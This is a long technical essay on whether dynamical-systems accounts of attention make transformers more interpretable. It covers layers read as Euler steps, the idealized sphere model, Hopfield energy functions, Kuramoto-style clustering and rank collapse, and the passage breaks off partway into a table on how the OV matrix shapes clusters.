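# Can dynamical-systems views of attention make transformers more interpretable?

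## Attention, layers as time, and what counts as an explanation

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, using an operation called attention to pass information between its parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most AI systems that write or converse now use it. Anyone with a copy of such a system can read every number in it, but cannot tell from the numbers alone how the system gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work this out.

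Some mathematicians and physicists study transformers as dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to a rule. They treat the layers as successive moments and the pieces of text as interacting objects. Depending on the version, the system resembles oscillators synchronizing (the Kuramoto model), a memory settling on a stored pattern (the Hopfield network) or particles gathering into clusters. Much of this work consists of proved theorems. It is less clear that these theorems explain what a particular trained model computes.

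### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list had 512 entries in the original model and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the network also needs some encoding of each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in each half of the original model. Each layer computes a change to every vector and adds it to that vector.

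*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, and that does no processing of its own. A token's state is its vector at a given layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the state into a score for every possible next token.

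Attention is the only step at which one token's state can affect another's. It runs in units called heads. A head has learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn a token state x_i into a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

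A_ij = exp(β q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(β q_i · k_m)

The head then adds the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij W_O v_j to the state of token i, where W_O is a fourth learned matrix that maps each v_j back to the size of the residual stream.

The factor β, called an inverse temperature in physics, controls how selective the weights are. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. With β = 1 they receive weights of about 0.73 and 0.27; with β = 5 the first receives more than 99 percent; with β = 0.1 the split is nearly even. Vaswani and colleagues set β to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector (64 in their model, so β = 1/8). They did this because the dot product of two random vectors tends to grow in size with d, and very large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes its output.

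The four matrices matter only in pairs. The dot product expands to q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK matrix, determines which tokens attend to which. The product W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate questions and illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model, record its attention weights, and run it again with the attention weights frozen at those values, the second output is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the model's nonlinearity is in choosing where to attend.

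A full layer runs several attention heads in parallel, eight in the original model, and adds their outputs. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then applies two matrix multiplications, with a simple nonlinear function between them, to each token state separately. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Normalization rescales the vectors to keep them from growing too large. Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax so that no token can use information from later ones.

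### Reading depth as time

Leave the details of a layer aside and its update has the form

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)),

where k is the layer number and f stands for everything the layer computes. Numerical analysts will recognize the shape. To follow a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) on a computer, the simplest recipe, Euler's method, takes a short step of length Δt in the direction that f gives: x(t+Δt) = x(t) + Δt f(x(t)). A layer is one such step with Δt = 1. A forward pass through the network then becomes a trajectory, with depth playing the part of time. Researchers first read residual networks for image recognition in this way. *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) writes out the same correspondence for a complete transformer layer, normalization included.

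One complication is that the feed-forward block in each layer acts on states that attention has already changed. *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence as a Lie–Trotter splitting, a standard way to advance an equation with two terms by handling one term and then the other. If attention and the feed-forward block instead take the same input and their outputs are added, the layer is a plain Euler step.

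Euler's method is accurate when the steps are small, and a step of length 1 may not be small enough. For dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, the exact value at time 1 is about 0.37. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.35, while a single step of 1 gives 0. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) proves that token states converge to the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows, provided the update satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which bounds how sharply its output can change with its input. Convergence in that limit does not establish that the approximation is accurate for a trained model, which has a fixed number of layers.

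A further condition is that neighboring layers do similar things. At the start of training they do not, because each layer's weights are drawn independently at random. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that with independent weights the deep limit cannot be a continuous model of finite width, since no well-behaved random process takes independent values at moments arbitrarily close together. The paper studies a limit in which width and depth both go to infinity. Treating depth as time is therefore exact as notation, but whether a smooth flow closely tracks a given network has to be checked for each model.

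*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) uses continuous time for convenience and notes that its results also hold in discrete steps. It makes larger concessions by removing parts of the transformer before the analysis begins.

### The idealized model on the sphere

The equation at the center of that work, and of much that followed it, is

dx_i/dt = P( Σ_j A_ij V x_j ).

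Here x_i is the state of token i, which the mathematical papers also call a particle. It is a vector of length one, so it lies on the surface of a sphere in as many dimensions as the vector has entries. A_ij is the attention weight from the formula above, with Q and K in place of W_Q and W_K. V corresponds to the OV matrix, so the sum is the ordinary output of one attention head. P keeps the token on the sphere by subtracting the part of the proposed movement y that points along x_i, leaving only movement along the surface: P(y) = y − ⟨x_i, y⟩ x_i.

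The model represents normalization by keeping vectors on a sphere. A common form of normalization divides each vector by its length and then multiplies it by a trained diagonal matrix, but the model omits the multiplication. Geshkovski and colleagues defend this omission with measurements from ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same diagonal matrix in every layer, with entries averaging 0.44 and varying by only 0.008. The sphere is a less accurate description of another common arrangement, which normalizes the input of each block and lets the residual stream grow.

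For most of their theorems, they also set Q, K and V to the identity matrix. Attention then depends only on how similar two token states are, and each token moves toward a weighted average of the others, with the most similar tokens weighted most heavily. This helps explain why clusters might form and why the two-dimensional case, where the sphere is a circle, resembles the Kuramoto model. The table lists the differences between this model and a language model in use.

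| Feature | Trained language model | Idealized sphere model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | Several | Usually one |
| Weights | Different in each layer | The same in every layer, often the identity |
| Feed-forward block | In every layer | None |
| Causal mask | Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens | All tokens attend to all tokens |
| Word order | Position affects attention | Shuffling the input merely shuffles the output |
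| Normalization | Includes a trained rescaling | Exact unit length |
| Depth | A fixed number of layers | Continuous time, often running to infinity |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Sharing weights across layers hurts performance in practice. When Zhong and colleagues made all 12 layers of a small image classifier use one set of weights, accuracy fell from 70.92 to 53.33 percent, though part of the loss came from the model shrinking from 5.5 million parameters to 0.7 million. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for text. On a standard corpus of Wikipedia articles, a small GPT-type model reached a perplexity of 22.87, while a shared-weight version reached 36.27. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) ALBERT shares its weights and is a useful model, but it fills in blanks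 in a text rather than writing one from left to right.

Setting the weight matrices to the identity is the most drastic step because it removes whatever the model has learned. The equation then applies the same rule to legal prose, computer code and random noise. It can describe how attention behaves by default, before training. That may still be worth knowing, but most interpretability researchers study trained models.

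### Circuits and induction heads

Elhage and colleagues compare their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The unit of explanation is the circuit, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, as a part of the model's computational graph whose components jointly contribute to some behavior. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off, or by swapping in their activity from another input, and measuring how the output changes. By the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behavior.

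The best-known example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so in the text "A B … A" it raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and whose output increases that token's score. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A begin with no information in common.

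This tradition simplifies the transformer too. The 2021 analysis also dropped the feed-forward blocks and ignored normalization, which the sphere model keeps. But it used the learned weights of a specific model, and its conclusions are about those weights.

### Four tests

A description of attention can be true, even provable, without helping anyone understand a model. Four tests determine whether it is useful: whether it is faithful to the model, predicts something new, leads to successful interventions, and improves on simpler methods. These tests overlap with the standards Barez and colleagues propose for interpretability in general, which include faithful attribution, completeness and causal validity, and with their complaint that many methods are never compared with an obvious baseline.

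**Fidelity** is whether the description holds for a trained model. If a theory implies that token states draw together with depth, the inner products between states should climb toward 1 from layer to layer, and anyone with access to a model's activations can check this. Geshkovski and colleagues checked ALBERT and found the expected rise over 24 layers. The result is encouraging but limited, because the published histogram comes from a single paragraph of Wikipedia, and ALBERT shares weights across layers, as the theory assumes, while most models do not.

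A theory should also make **new predictions**. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads really match and copy, they should work on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which is useless. The attention patterns matched this prediction. A clustering theory might similarly predict the layer at which two groups of tokens merge in a given model, before anyone looks. Explaining clusters that others have already reported is much weaker evidence for a theory.

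The third test is **intervention**, which means changing something the theory identifies as important and checking whether behavior changes as the theory implies. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports disabling all induction heads in models that were learning to predict an artificial sequence from context. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, which suggests that something else in it contributes. Disabling an equal number of other heads made little difference. Without that control, the result would be much weaker evidence, since damaging any network tends to hurt its performance. For a dynamical theory, the natural thing to change is a quantity such as β. Raising it in one head should alter the output in a way that the theory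 specifies beforehand.

The last point is **advantage over simpler methods**. Two simple methods are always available. A linear probe is a classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, directly from a token's state. An attention map is a picture of the weights A_ij. More elaborate tools do not always outperform these. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features and take much more compute, at detecting known concepts. The attention map of an induction head shows where the head attends, but the reason it attends there lies partly in an earlier layer, which the map leaves out. A dynamical description that follows states across layers might supply this missing information, which would justify the extra mathematics.

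### Explaining a model and designing one

All four tests concern models already trained for ordinary purposes. Another approach is to build models that are easier to interpret from the start, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. Their examples include transformers whose training forces nearly all weights to zero, so that the remaining circuits are small. These transformers need more computation to train and, so far, have been difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

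Dynamical ideas have also contributed to transformer design. When Zhong and colleagues placed attention and the feed-forward block side by side, as the Euler reading suggests, the accuracy of their image classifier rose from 66.02 to 70.92 percent. A more accurate integration rule raised it to 72.66 percent. These are performance gains in small models, and they show little about what the original classifier was computing.

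Tong and colleagues built a transformer whose weights are smooth functions of depth, then tracked the eigenvalues of its QK and OV matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches particular directions. The eigenvalues changed gradually from layer to layer and grew toward the final layers, and from this they inferred that induction heads are probably in the last layer. When they applied the same analysis to ordinary transformers, they found no clear pattern across the layers, so the smoothness came from the way they had built the weights.

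## Theory: attention as energy minimization

An energy function assigns each state of a system a number that only falls (or only rises) as the system runs. If a trained transformer had a known energy function, researchers could use its lowest points to tell where a computation was heading without following it layer by layer. Researchers have found several energy functions for attention. They differ in which vectors move and which stay fixed, and each holds only under conditions on the weight matrices that ordinary training does not impose.

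### Memories as low points

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of two-state units that stores patterns as low points of an energy function. The network starts from a cue, which is a damaged copy of a stored pattern. The units then update one at a time, each change lowers the energy, and the network stops when no single change would lower it further. As Dehghani (2026) explains in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, the proof that the network will stop requires symmetric connections, meaning that any two units influence each other equally strongly. The proof guarantees only that the network reaches some low point, which may be a blend of several patterns instead of the one the cue came from.

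The original network can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit. Beyond that, the patterns interfere with each other too much to be recalled reliably. Later versions reduced the interference by changing the energy so that a close match counts for far more than many weak ones. The original energy squares the overlap between the state and each pattern. Raising the overlap to the power n instead lets the capacity grow in proportion to the number of units raised to the power n − 1, and replacing the power with an exponential lets the capacity grow exponentially with the number of units.

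Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, carried the exponential version over to vectors of ordinary real numbers. Suppose the patterns x_1, …, x_N are the columns of a matrix X, and ξ is the current state. Their energy is

E(ξ) = ½ ξᵀξ − (1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_iᵀξ) + constant.

The second term, the log-sum-exp, behaves like a smoothed maximum. It is large when ξ has a large dot product with at least one pattern, and the minus sign turns that into low energy. The first term stops ξ from lowering the energy simply by growing longer. The rule for updating the state is

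ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

This is the attention calculation, with ξ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

Each update lowers the energy E because the log-sum-exp function is convex. Its negative is therefore concave and lies on or below any of its tangent planes. Replacing the negative log-sum-exp term in E with its tangent plane at the current state gives a bowl-shaped function that equals E at that state and is nowhere below it. The minimum of this function is at X softmax(β Xᵀξ), which is the updated state. Unless the state was already at the minimum, the update lowers the bowl-shaped function, and E falls too because it is no higher than that function at the new state. The update is also a gradient descent step with a step size of one, because the gradient of E is ξ − X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

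### Two patterns and a cue

A small example shows how much the new state depends on β. Let the stored patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the cue be (0.6, 0.4), which is somewhat closer to the first. The dot products are 0.6 and 0.4, and the softmax turns them into the two entries of the new state.

| β | After one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.93, 0.07) |
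| 10 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

At β = 1, each step roughly halves the difference between the two entries, and the state ends at the mean of the patterns, losing the information in the cue. At β = 10, the state moves most of the way to the first pattern in one step and almost all the way in two, while the energy (constants included) falls from 0.217 to 0.083 and then to 0.069. The behavior changes at β = 2. If the entries differ by δ > 0, one step changes the difference to tanh(βδ/2), which is always smaller than δ when β is below 2. Above 2, small differences grow until they level off.

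The middle row matters most for transformers, since an attention layer takes only one step of this descent, and one step does not always retrieve a stored pattern. At β = 3, repeated steps would eventually retrieve the first pattern fairly well, but a single step barely moves the cue. Anyone who sees a head produce (0.65, 0.35) cannot tell from this output alone whether further steps would lead to a stored pattern or to an average.

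Replacing the softmax also changes the outcome. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives an energy whose update uses sparsemax, which also produces weights that sum to one but can set some of them to exactly zero. With the same patterns and cue, sparsemax at β = 10 gives weights of 1 and 0, so one step retrieves the first pattern exactly. At β = 1 it returns the cue unchanged, and every mixture of the two patterns is a fixed point.

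### How much the memory can store

The claim of exponential storage rests on a particular definition. A pattern counts as stored if it has a sphere around it within which every starting point converges to a single fixed point, and if the spheres around different patterns do not overlap. For random patterns of equal length in d dimensions, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

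√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends mainly on β and on the length of the patterns.

This grows exponentially with d, but it can still be small. The paper works out c for two cases with β = 1 and p = 0.001. In 20 dimensions, c is about 3.15, which guarantees seven patterns. In 75 dimensions, with shorter patterns, c is about 1.37, which guarantees ten. For 64 dimensions, the size of a head in the original transformer, and patterns of length 24, the formula guarantees about 1.7 million patterns at β = 1 but only seven at β = 1/8, the value Vaswani and colleagues chose. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be far higher. Still, we can infer little about a particular head from exponential growth unless we know how long its keys and queries are, because longer vectors have the same effect as a larger β.

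The theorem also assumes random patterns, and the keys that a head computes from a paragraph of text are not random. What matters for an individual pattern is its separation, Δ_i, defined as the dot product of x_i with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update brings the state to within

2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM))

of the pattern x_i. Here M is the length of the longest pattern, and r is the distance from x_i to the cue or to its own fixed point, whichever is larger. With well-separated patterns and a good cue, the error is tiny. In the example above, however, Δ is 1, M is 1 and r is 0.57, so the quantity in the inner brackets is negative. At β = 10 the bound comes to about 7, which is useless when the patterns themselves are only 1.4 apart. One-step retrieval is a theorem about cues that are already close to their target.

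What happens to patterns that are poorly separated depends on their arrangement, and there are three kinds of fixed point:

- If no pattern stands out from the rest, the state settles near the average of all of them.
- If a few patterns resemble each other and are far from the others, it settles near the average of that group.
- If a pattern is well separated, it settles close to that one pattern.

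Ramsauer and colleagues call the group average a metastable state, although a state that starts nearby converges to it and stays there. In the mathematics of clustering, the same term means an arrangement that lasts a long time and then breaks up. Take two patterns of length one that point 10 degrees to either side of (1, 0), and a third at (−1, 0). At β = 10, a cue near the pair ends at their average, (0.98, 0). The two become separate memories only when β exceeds about 33, so the number of separate memories depends on β as well as on the patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues used these categories to sort the heads of BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, by how many tokens each head averages over.

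### When every token moves

The patterns in a Hopfield network stay where they are while the state moves among them. In a transformer the keys come from the tokens, and attention updates all the tokens at once. The sphere model that Geshkovski and colleagues study keeps this feature, and it has a different energy:

E(x_1, …, x_n) = (1/2β) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β⟨V x_i, x_j⟩).

This interaction energy adds up a contribution from every pair of tokens. Start with the case where Q, K and V are all the identity. The derivative of E with respect to x_i is Σ_j exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) x_j, which is the output of attention for token i multiplied by Z_i, the denominator of its softmax. Since tokens stay on the sphere, only the part of this vector along the surface counts, and that part is Z_i times the token's velocity. The energy therefore changes at the rate

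dE/dt = Σ_i Z_i |dx_i/dt|²,

which is never negative. This energy rises along the flow, where the Hopfield energy falls. The direction is only a matter of sign, and some papers put a minus in front to get a quantity that decreases. What matters is where the highest point lies. Geshkovski and colleagues show that E is greatest when all tokens sit at the same place and least when they spread evenly over the sphere, so climbing this energy means drawing together.

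The two vectors from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0, 1), stay apart indefinitely as stored patterns at β = 10, and each can capture a nearby cue. As tokens, however, they attract each other and eventually meet halfway, at (0.71, 0.71), whatever the value of β. At β = 10 the attention weight between them is only about 1 in 22,000, so they approach very slowly at first. Someone looking at a short stretch of the process might mistake them for two stable memories.

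A gradient flow must move all the tokens together in the direction that increases the energy fastest, so raising the energy is not enough. Attention moves each token in the right direction but divides its speed by Z_i, which differs from token to token. Geshkovski and colleagues account for this by changing the metric, the rule for measuring the size of a movement. They multiply the squared length of token i's movement by Z_i. Under this metric, attention is exactly the gradient flow of E if V = QᵀK and this matrix is symmetric. They also study a simpler model that replaces every Z_i with n, the number of tokens. It is a gradient flow under the ordinary metric and behaves in much the same way.

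The condition on the matrices is very restrictive. V = QᵀK means that a head's OV matrix equals its QK matrix, but a head that locates a token by its position and copies its meaning needs the two to differ. Symmetry means that, before the softmax, the score from token i to token j equals the score from j to i, but a head that attends from a verb to its subject need not give the same score in the other direction.

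In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) relax these requirements a little. They prove that a single head with an asymmetric QK matrix can still have an energy if the matrix's antisymmetric part has no effect on any pair of vectors in the space spanned by the initial token states. The OV matrix must equal the symmetric part of the QK matrix, and that symmetric part must map the space into itself. This mainly helps with short inputs, because once a prompt has as many linearly independent token states as each state has entries, the states span the whole space and the QK matrix must be symmetric. They also find an energy for several heads together, without the sphere constraint, if each head meets similar conditions and the heads work in mutually orthogonal subspaces.

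When no energy function exists, Tomihari and Karakida use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that relates a small change in the states before an update to the resulting change after it. From the Jacobians of successive updates, they compute the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which small differences grow. Nearby states converge if the exponent is negative, as they do when a system settles into a stable minimum, and diverge if it is positive. Among models that run one attention block repeatedly, they found that those that performed well had a largest exponent close to zero. This is evidence against assuming that useful computation in attention consists of settling to a minimum, even in looped models, where settling would be most natural.

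### Layers designed to have an energy

Ordinary attention needs a symmetric QK matrix to minimize the interaction energy because each token appears in that energy as both a query and a key, but attention updates the token only through its role as a query. If the matrix is symmetric, both roles would change the token in the same way, so the query-based update is enough. Otherwise, a designer can add the missing key term to the update.

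Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Energy Transformer*. Their attention energy is a sum over tokens, with a log-sum-exp for each one over the keys of all the others. Differentiating it for token i gives an update proportional to

Σ_j A_ij W_Qᵀ k_j + Σ_j A_ji W_Kᵀ q_j,

where j runs over the other tokens. The first sum is ordinary attention, with values computed from the keys. The second has no counterpart in a standard transformer. It pulls token i toward the queries of the tokens that attend to it, and without it repeated updates need not lower the energy. It also doubles the computation that attention requires.

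The feed-forward block has to change too. It normally uses one matrix to expand each token state and an unrelated one to shrink it again. Hoover and colleagues use the same matrix for both, transposed the second time, which turns the block into a Hopfield network whose memories are the rows of the matrix. This block runs alongside attention instead of after it, so that the update follows the gradient of the sum of the two energies. Layer normalization can stay because its derivatives have the property needed to keep the total energy from rising. Finally, a single layer, applied repeatedly with the same weights, replaces the usual stack.

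Hoover and colleagues trained this model to fill in photographs with half of their patches hidden. After 12 steps it reproduced textures such as dog fur well, but it had trouble with larger structure and, in one case, did not produce both of a dog's eyes. Every intermediate state is in the same space as the final answer, so the researchers could display the states, the stored memories and the separate contributions of the two energies as pictures. Early on, attention supplied nearly all the useful signal by bringing information from visible patches to hidden ones. Later, attention added only a blur, and the Hopfield block sharpened the details. A version with several such blocks stacked also beat the competing methods on seven of eight datasets for classifying molecules and proteins.

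Few dynamical accounts of attention show a computation in progress this directly. That depends on the model's design, however, and in a standard transformer, a decoder made for the final states isn't guaranteed to give meaningful results on earlier ones.

The extra term causes trouble for models that write text. If a later token attends to an earlier one, the second sum changes the earlier token according to the later one's query, and so carries information backward, which is what the causal mask exists to prevent. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, avoid the problem by holding the context fixed. They give each token i its own energy, which depends on a movable vector z that starts at x_i:

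E_i(z) = −(1/β) Σ_heads log Σ_{j≤i} exp(β zᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j).

The states x_j are constants here, as the stored patterns are in a Hopfield network. One gradient step of length one yields

x_i + Σ_heads Σ_{j≤i} A_ij W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

This is ordinary multi-head causal attention with a residual connection, except that W_V equals W_K and W_O equals the transpose of W_Q. The OV and QK matrices must still be equal, but they need not be symmetric, because each token now moves only as a query. The feed-forward block can be interpreted similarly if its expanding and shrinking matrices are transposes of each other.

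E_i lacks the Hopfield energy's ½ zᵀz term, which makes a Hopfield update replace the old state with an average of patterns. Without that term, the update adds the average to the old state, as a transformer does. But the term also gives the Hopfield energy a lower bound. E_i is concave, so a gradient step of any length lowers it, and in general it has no minimum for the state to settle into. This holds for every choice of W_Q and W_K, including random ones, so we can't infer anything about what a layer has learned from the fact that it lowers such an energy. For that, we have to examine the shape of the particular energy, which means studying the weights.

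### What tying the weights costs

Xu and colleagues tested their layers in language models with 86 to 256 million parameters, against a baseline with the design of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Tying the attention matrices removed about half of the attention parameters and raised perplexity only slightly. Tying the feed-forward matrices removed a third of their parameters and raised perplexity more. Widening the blocks to restore the original parameter count made the models slightly better than the baseline, but required more computation.

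The energy view also motivated taking more than one step per layer, with the context still fixed. Two steps consistently beat one, and some models with two-step tied attention outperformed the baseline with fewer parameters. Running an ordinary attention or feed-forward block twice brought little or no gain, so the benefit did not come from repetition alone. Three or more steps did not help consistently. Xu and colleagues also tried rescaling the gradient with a small learned matrix, as some optimization methods do. This made little difference, but an extra diagonal matrix in the attention scores was essential for good performance. Models built entirely from two-step energy layers trained stably and roughly matched Llama's perplexity. At the 256-million-parameter scale, they outperformed Llama with fewer parameters, although they had two more layers in that comparison.

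Llama follows current practice in encoding word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions. Under the tying rule, the values would also have to rotate, by a different amount for each query, which would take a lot of memory. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues instead subtracted from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens.

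The experiments are good evidence that small language models can work without separate QK and OV matrices. They do not show that a standard model, which is free to make the two different, learns to make them similar, because Xu and colleagues report perplexity, which does not measure that similarity. A direct test would be to measure how close W_O W_V is to W_Qᵀ W_K in the heads of a trained model.

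### From one step to a stack of layers

A single step of attention is identical to a Hopfield update if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues reach the general form by multiplying the result by another matrix, which makes the values a function of the keys. They then substitute a free value matrix, as real transformers do. The weights A_ij are still those of a Hopfield update, but the output is a different vector and need not be near the low-energy point that the weights indicate. Dehghani describes such a head as a softmax memory lookup that is no longer automatically a step toward a fixed point of the energy. Hu and colleagues note that the equivalence holds only when the update runs once.

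Each layer of a 24-layer transformer has its own matrices, and so its own patterns, cue and energy, which means the model is not repeating one update 24 times. Even a difference in β alone can undo the descent. In the two-pattern example, if the first layer has β = 10 and the second has β = 1, with everything else the same, the first layer moves the state from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.88, 0.12) and the second moves it back to (0.68, 0.32). The first layer lowers its own energy from 0.217 to 0.083, but the second layer, while lowering its own energy, raises the first layer's to 0.168. Neither energy describes the two layers together, and the final state is not a minimum of either.

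Sharing weights across layers, as ALBERT does, removes this obstacle but leaves the others. The OV matrix still differs from the QK matrix, the heads' updates point in different directions, the feed-forward block's input and output weights are not tied, and the keys change at every step. *Energy Transformer* meets all the conditions, but only by changing nearly every part of the layer.

For a standard model, then, the Hopfield account applies to one head on one input. From the keys, the query and β, one can calculate how well separated the patterns are, whether repeated updates would end at one of them or at an average, and how far a single step goes toward that end. Researchers can check these predictions in any model whose weights they have. An attention map already shows how many tokens a head averages over, so the energy is useful only for predicting what the map does not show, such as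 how the head's output would change if someone raised β or moved two keys closer together.

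## Theory: attention as synchronization, and why tokens cluster

With identity weights, attention raises an energy that is greatest when all tokens are at the same point. Physicists have studied this kind of clustering since the 1970s in a simpler system, the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators. Mathematicians have proved that tokens in the sphere model almost always end up in a single cluster, but under the same equations this can take far more layers than a transformer has.

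### Oscillators and tokens on a circle

The Kuramoto model describes n oscillators, each a point moving around a circle. The phase θ_i is the angle that oscillator i has reached, and it changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/n) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i).

Here ω_i is the speed at which oscillator i would turn by itself, and K (not the key matrix) is the coupling strength. The sine term pulls each oscillator toward the phases of the others. If K is small, the oscillators keep turning at their own speeds. Above a threshold, some lock together, and if K is very large, they all do.

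When all the oscillators have the same natural speed, ω_i drops out of the equation in a frame rotating at that speed, leaving only the attraction. From almost every starting arrangement, the oscillators end up in phase.

To get from attention to this model, suppose that token states have two entries and length one, so that x_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i). The dot product of two states is then cos(θ_j − θ_i). With identity weights, token i gives token j the attention weight exp(β cos(θ_j − θ_i))/Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The projection P keeps only the part of x_j that points along the circle at x_i. That direction is (−sin θ_i, cos θ_i), and its dot product with x_j is sin θ_j cos θ_i − cos θ_j sin θ_i, which equals sin(θ_j − θ_i). The sphere model therefore becomes

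dθ_i/dt = (1/Z_i) Σ_j exp(β cos(θ_j − θ_i)) sin(θ_j − θ_i).

At β = 0, every exponential equals 1 and Z_i equals n. As Geshkovski and colleagues point out, the dynamics then reduce to the Kuramoto model with identical oscillators and K = 1.

Raising β makes each token respond mainly to its near neighbors. In the Kuramoto model, the pull is strongest between oscillators 90 degrees apart. If we ignore Z_i, the exponential moves this peak to about 39 degrees at β = 2 and 18 degrees at β = 10. For large β, the peak is at roughly 1/√β radians, and the pull fades quickly at larger angles.

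The analogy covers only part of the Kuramoto model. Much of the interest in real oscillators comes from their different natural speeds, which compete with the coupling, and identity-weight attention has no equivalent. Language models also don't have two-dimensional token states, but the circle is useful because the calculations are easy to follow there.

### Collapse without skip connections

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved an earlier theorem about tokens converging, without using oscillators. They studied stacks of attention layers with any number of heads and different weights in each layer. They left out the feed-forward blocks and the skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Without skip connections there is no residual stream, and every layer overwrites the token states.

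Dong and colleagues measure how far the states are from being identical. They find the single vector that best approximates all the states, subtract it from each one, and take the size r of what is left. After L layers,

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L), with c = 4bH/√d.

H is the number of heads per layer, d is the number of entries in a query, and b is an upper limit on the size of the weights, measured as the product of a norm of the QK matrix and a norm of the OV matrix. In effect, each layer turns r into at most c·r³. With c = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

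The cube comes from the softmax, which ignores any amount added equally to all of a token's scores. When the states are nearly identical, the only differences between tokens' scores that affect the softmax are products of two small deviations, so they are of order r². All tokens therefore have almost the same attention weights. Their outputs differ only by the order-r² differences in weights multiplied by the order-r differences between states, which gives r³.

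The bound shrinks with depth only if the starting spread is below 1/√c. For large weights or widely spread tokens, it grows and does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues call their estimate pessimistic because pure attention collapsed in their experiments under much broader conditions.

Skip connections change the result because they let information bypass attention. Dong and colleagues write the output as a sum over paths, each of which goes through one head or bypasses attention at every layer. One path bypasses attention at every layer and delivers the input unchanged. They prove that infinitely many choices of weights preserve the original spread, but their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. This proof falls well short of showing that a trained model's weights prevent collapse. They also show that feed-forward blocks can slow the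 collapse and that layer normalization does not stop it.

Later work has made the role of skip connections more precise. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a result that skip connections prevent rank collapse only in combination with large weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how strong the skip connections and how large the initial weights should be for an untrained model to avoid both rank collapse and the opposite problem, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens.

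The sphere model includes a skip connection, since dx_i/dt is a change added to the existing state. Its tokens still gather at one point, but much more slowly than Dong's theorem suggests.

### How the OV matrix shapes the clusters

The outcome can differ when V is not the identity. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, kept the skip connection but dropped the sphere constraint. Their model has one head, no feed-forward blocks and the same weight matrices at all times. Without normalization the states usually grow exponentially, so the theorems describe rescaled states z_i = exp(−tV) x_i, with the growth that V alone would cause divided out. The rescaling does not change the attention weights.

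Where the rescaled states end up depends mainly on the eigenvalues of V, the factors by which it stretches particular directions.

| OV matrix V | Condition on Q and K | Where the states go |
|---|---|---|
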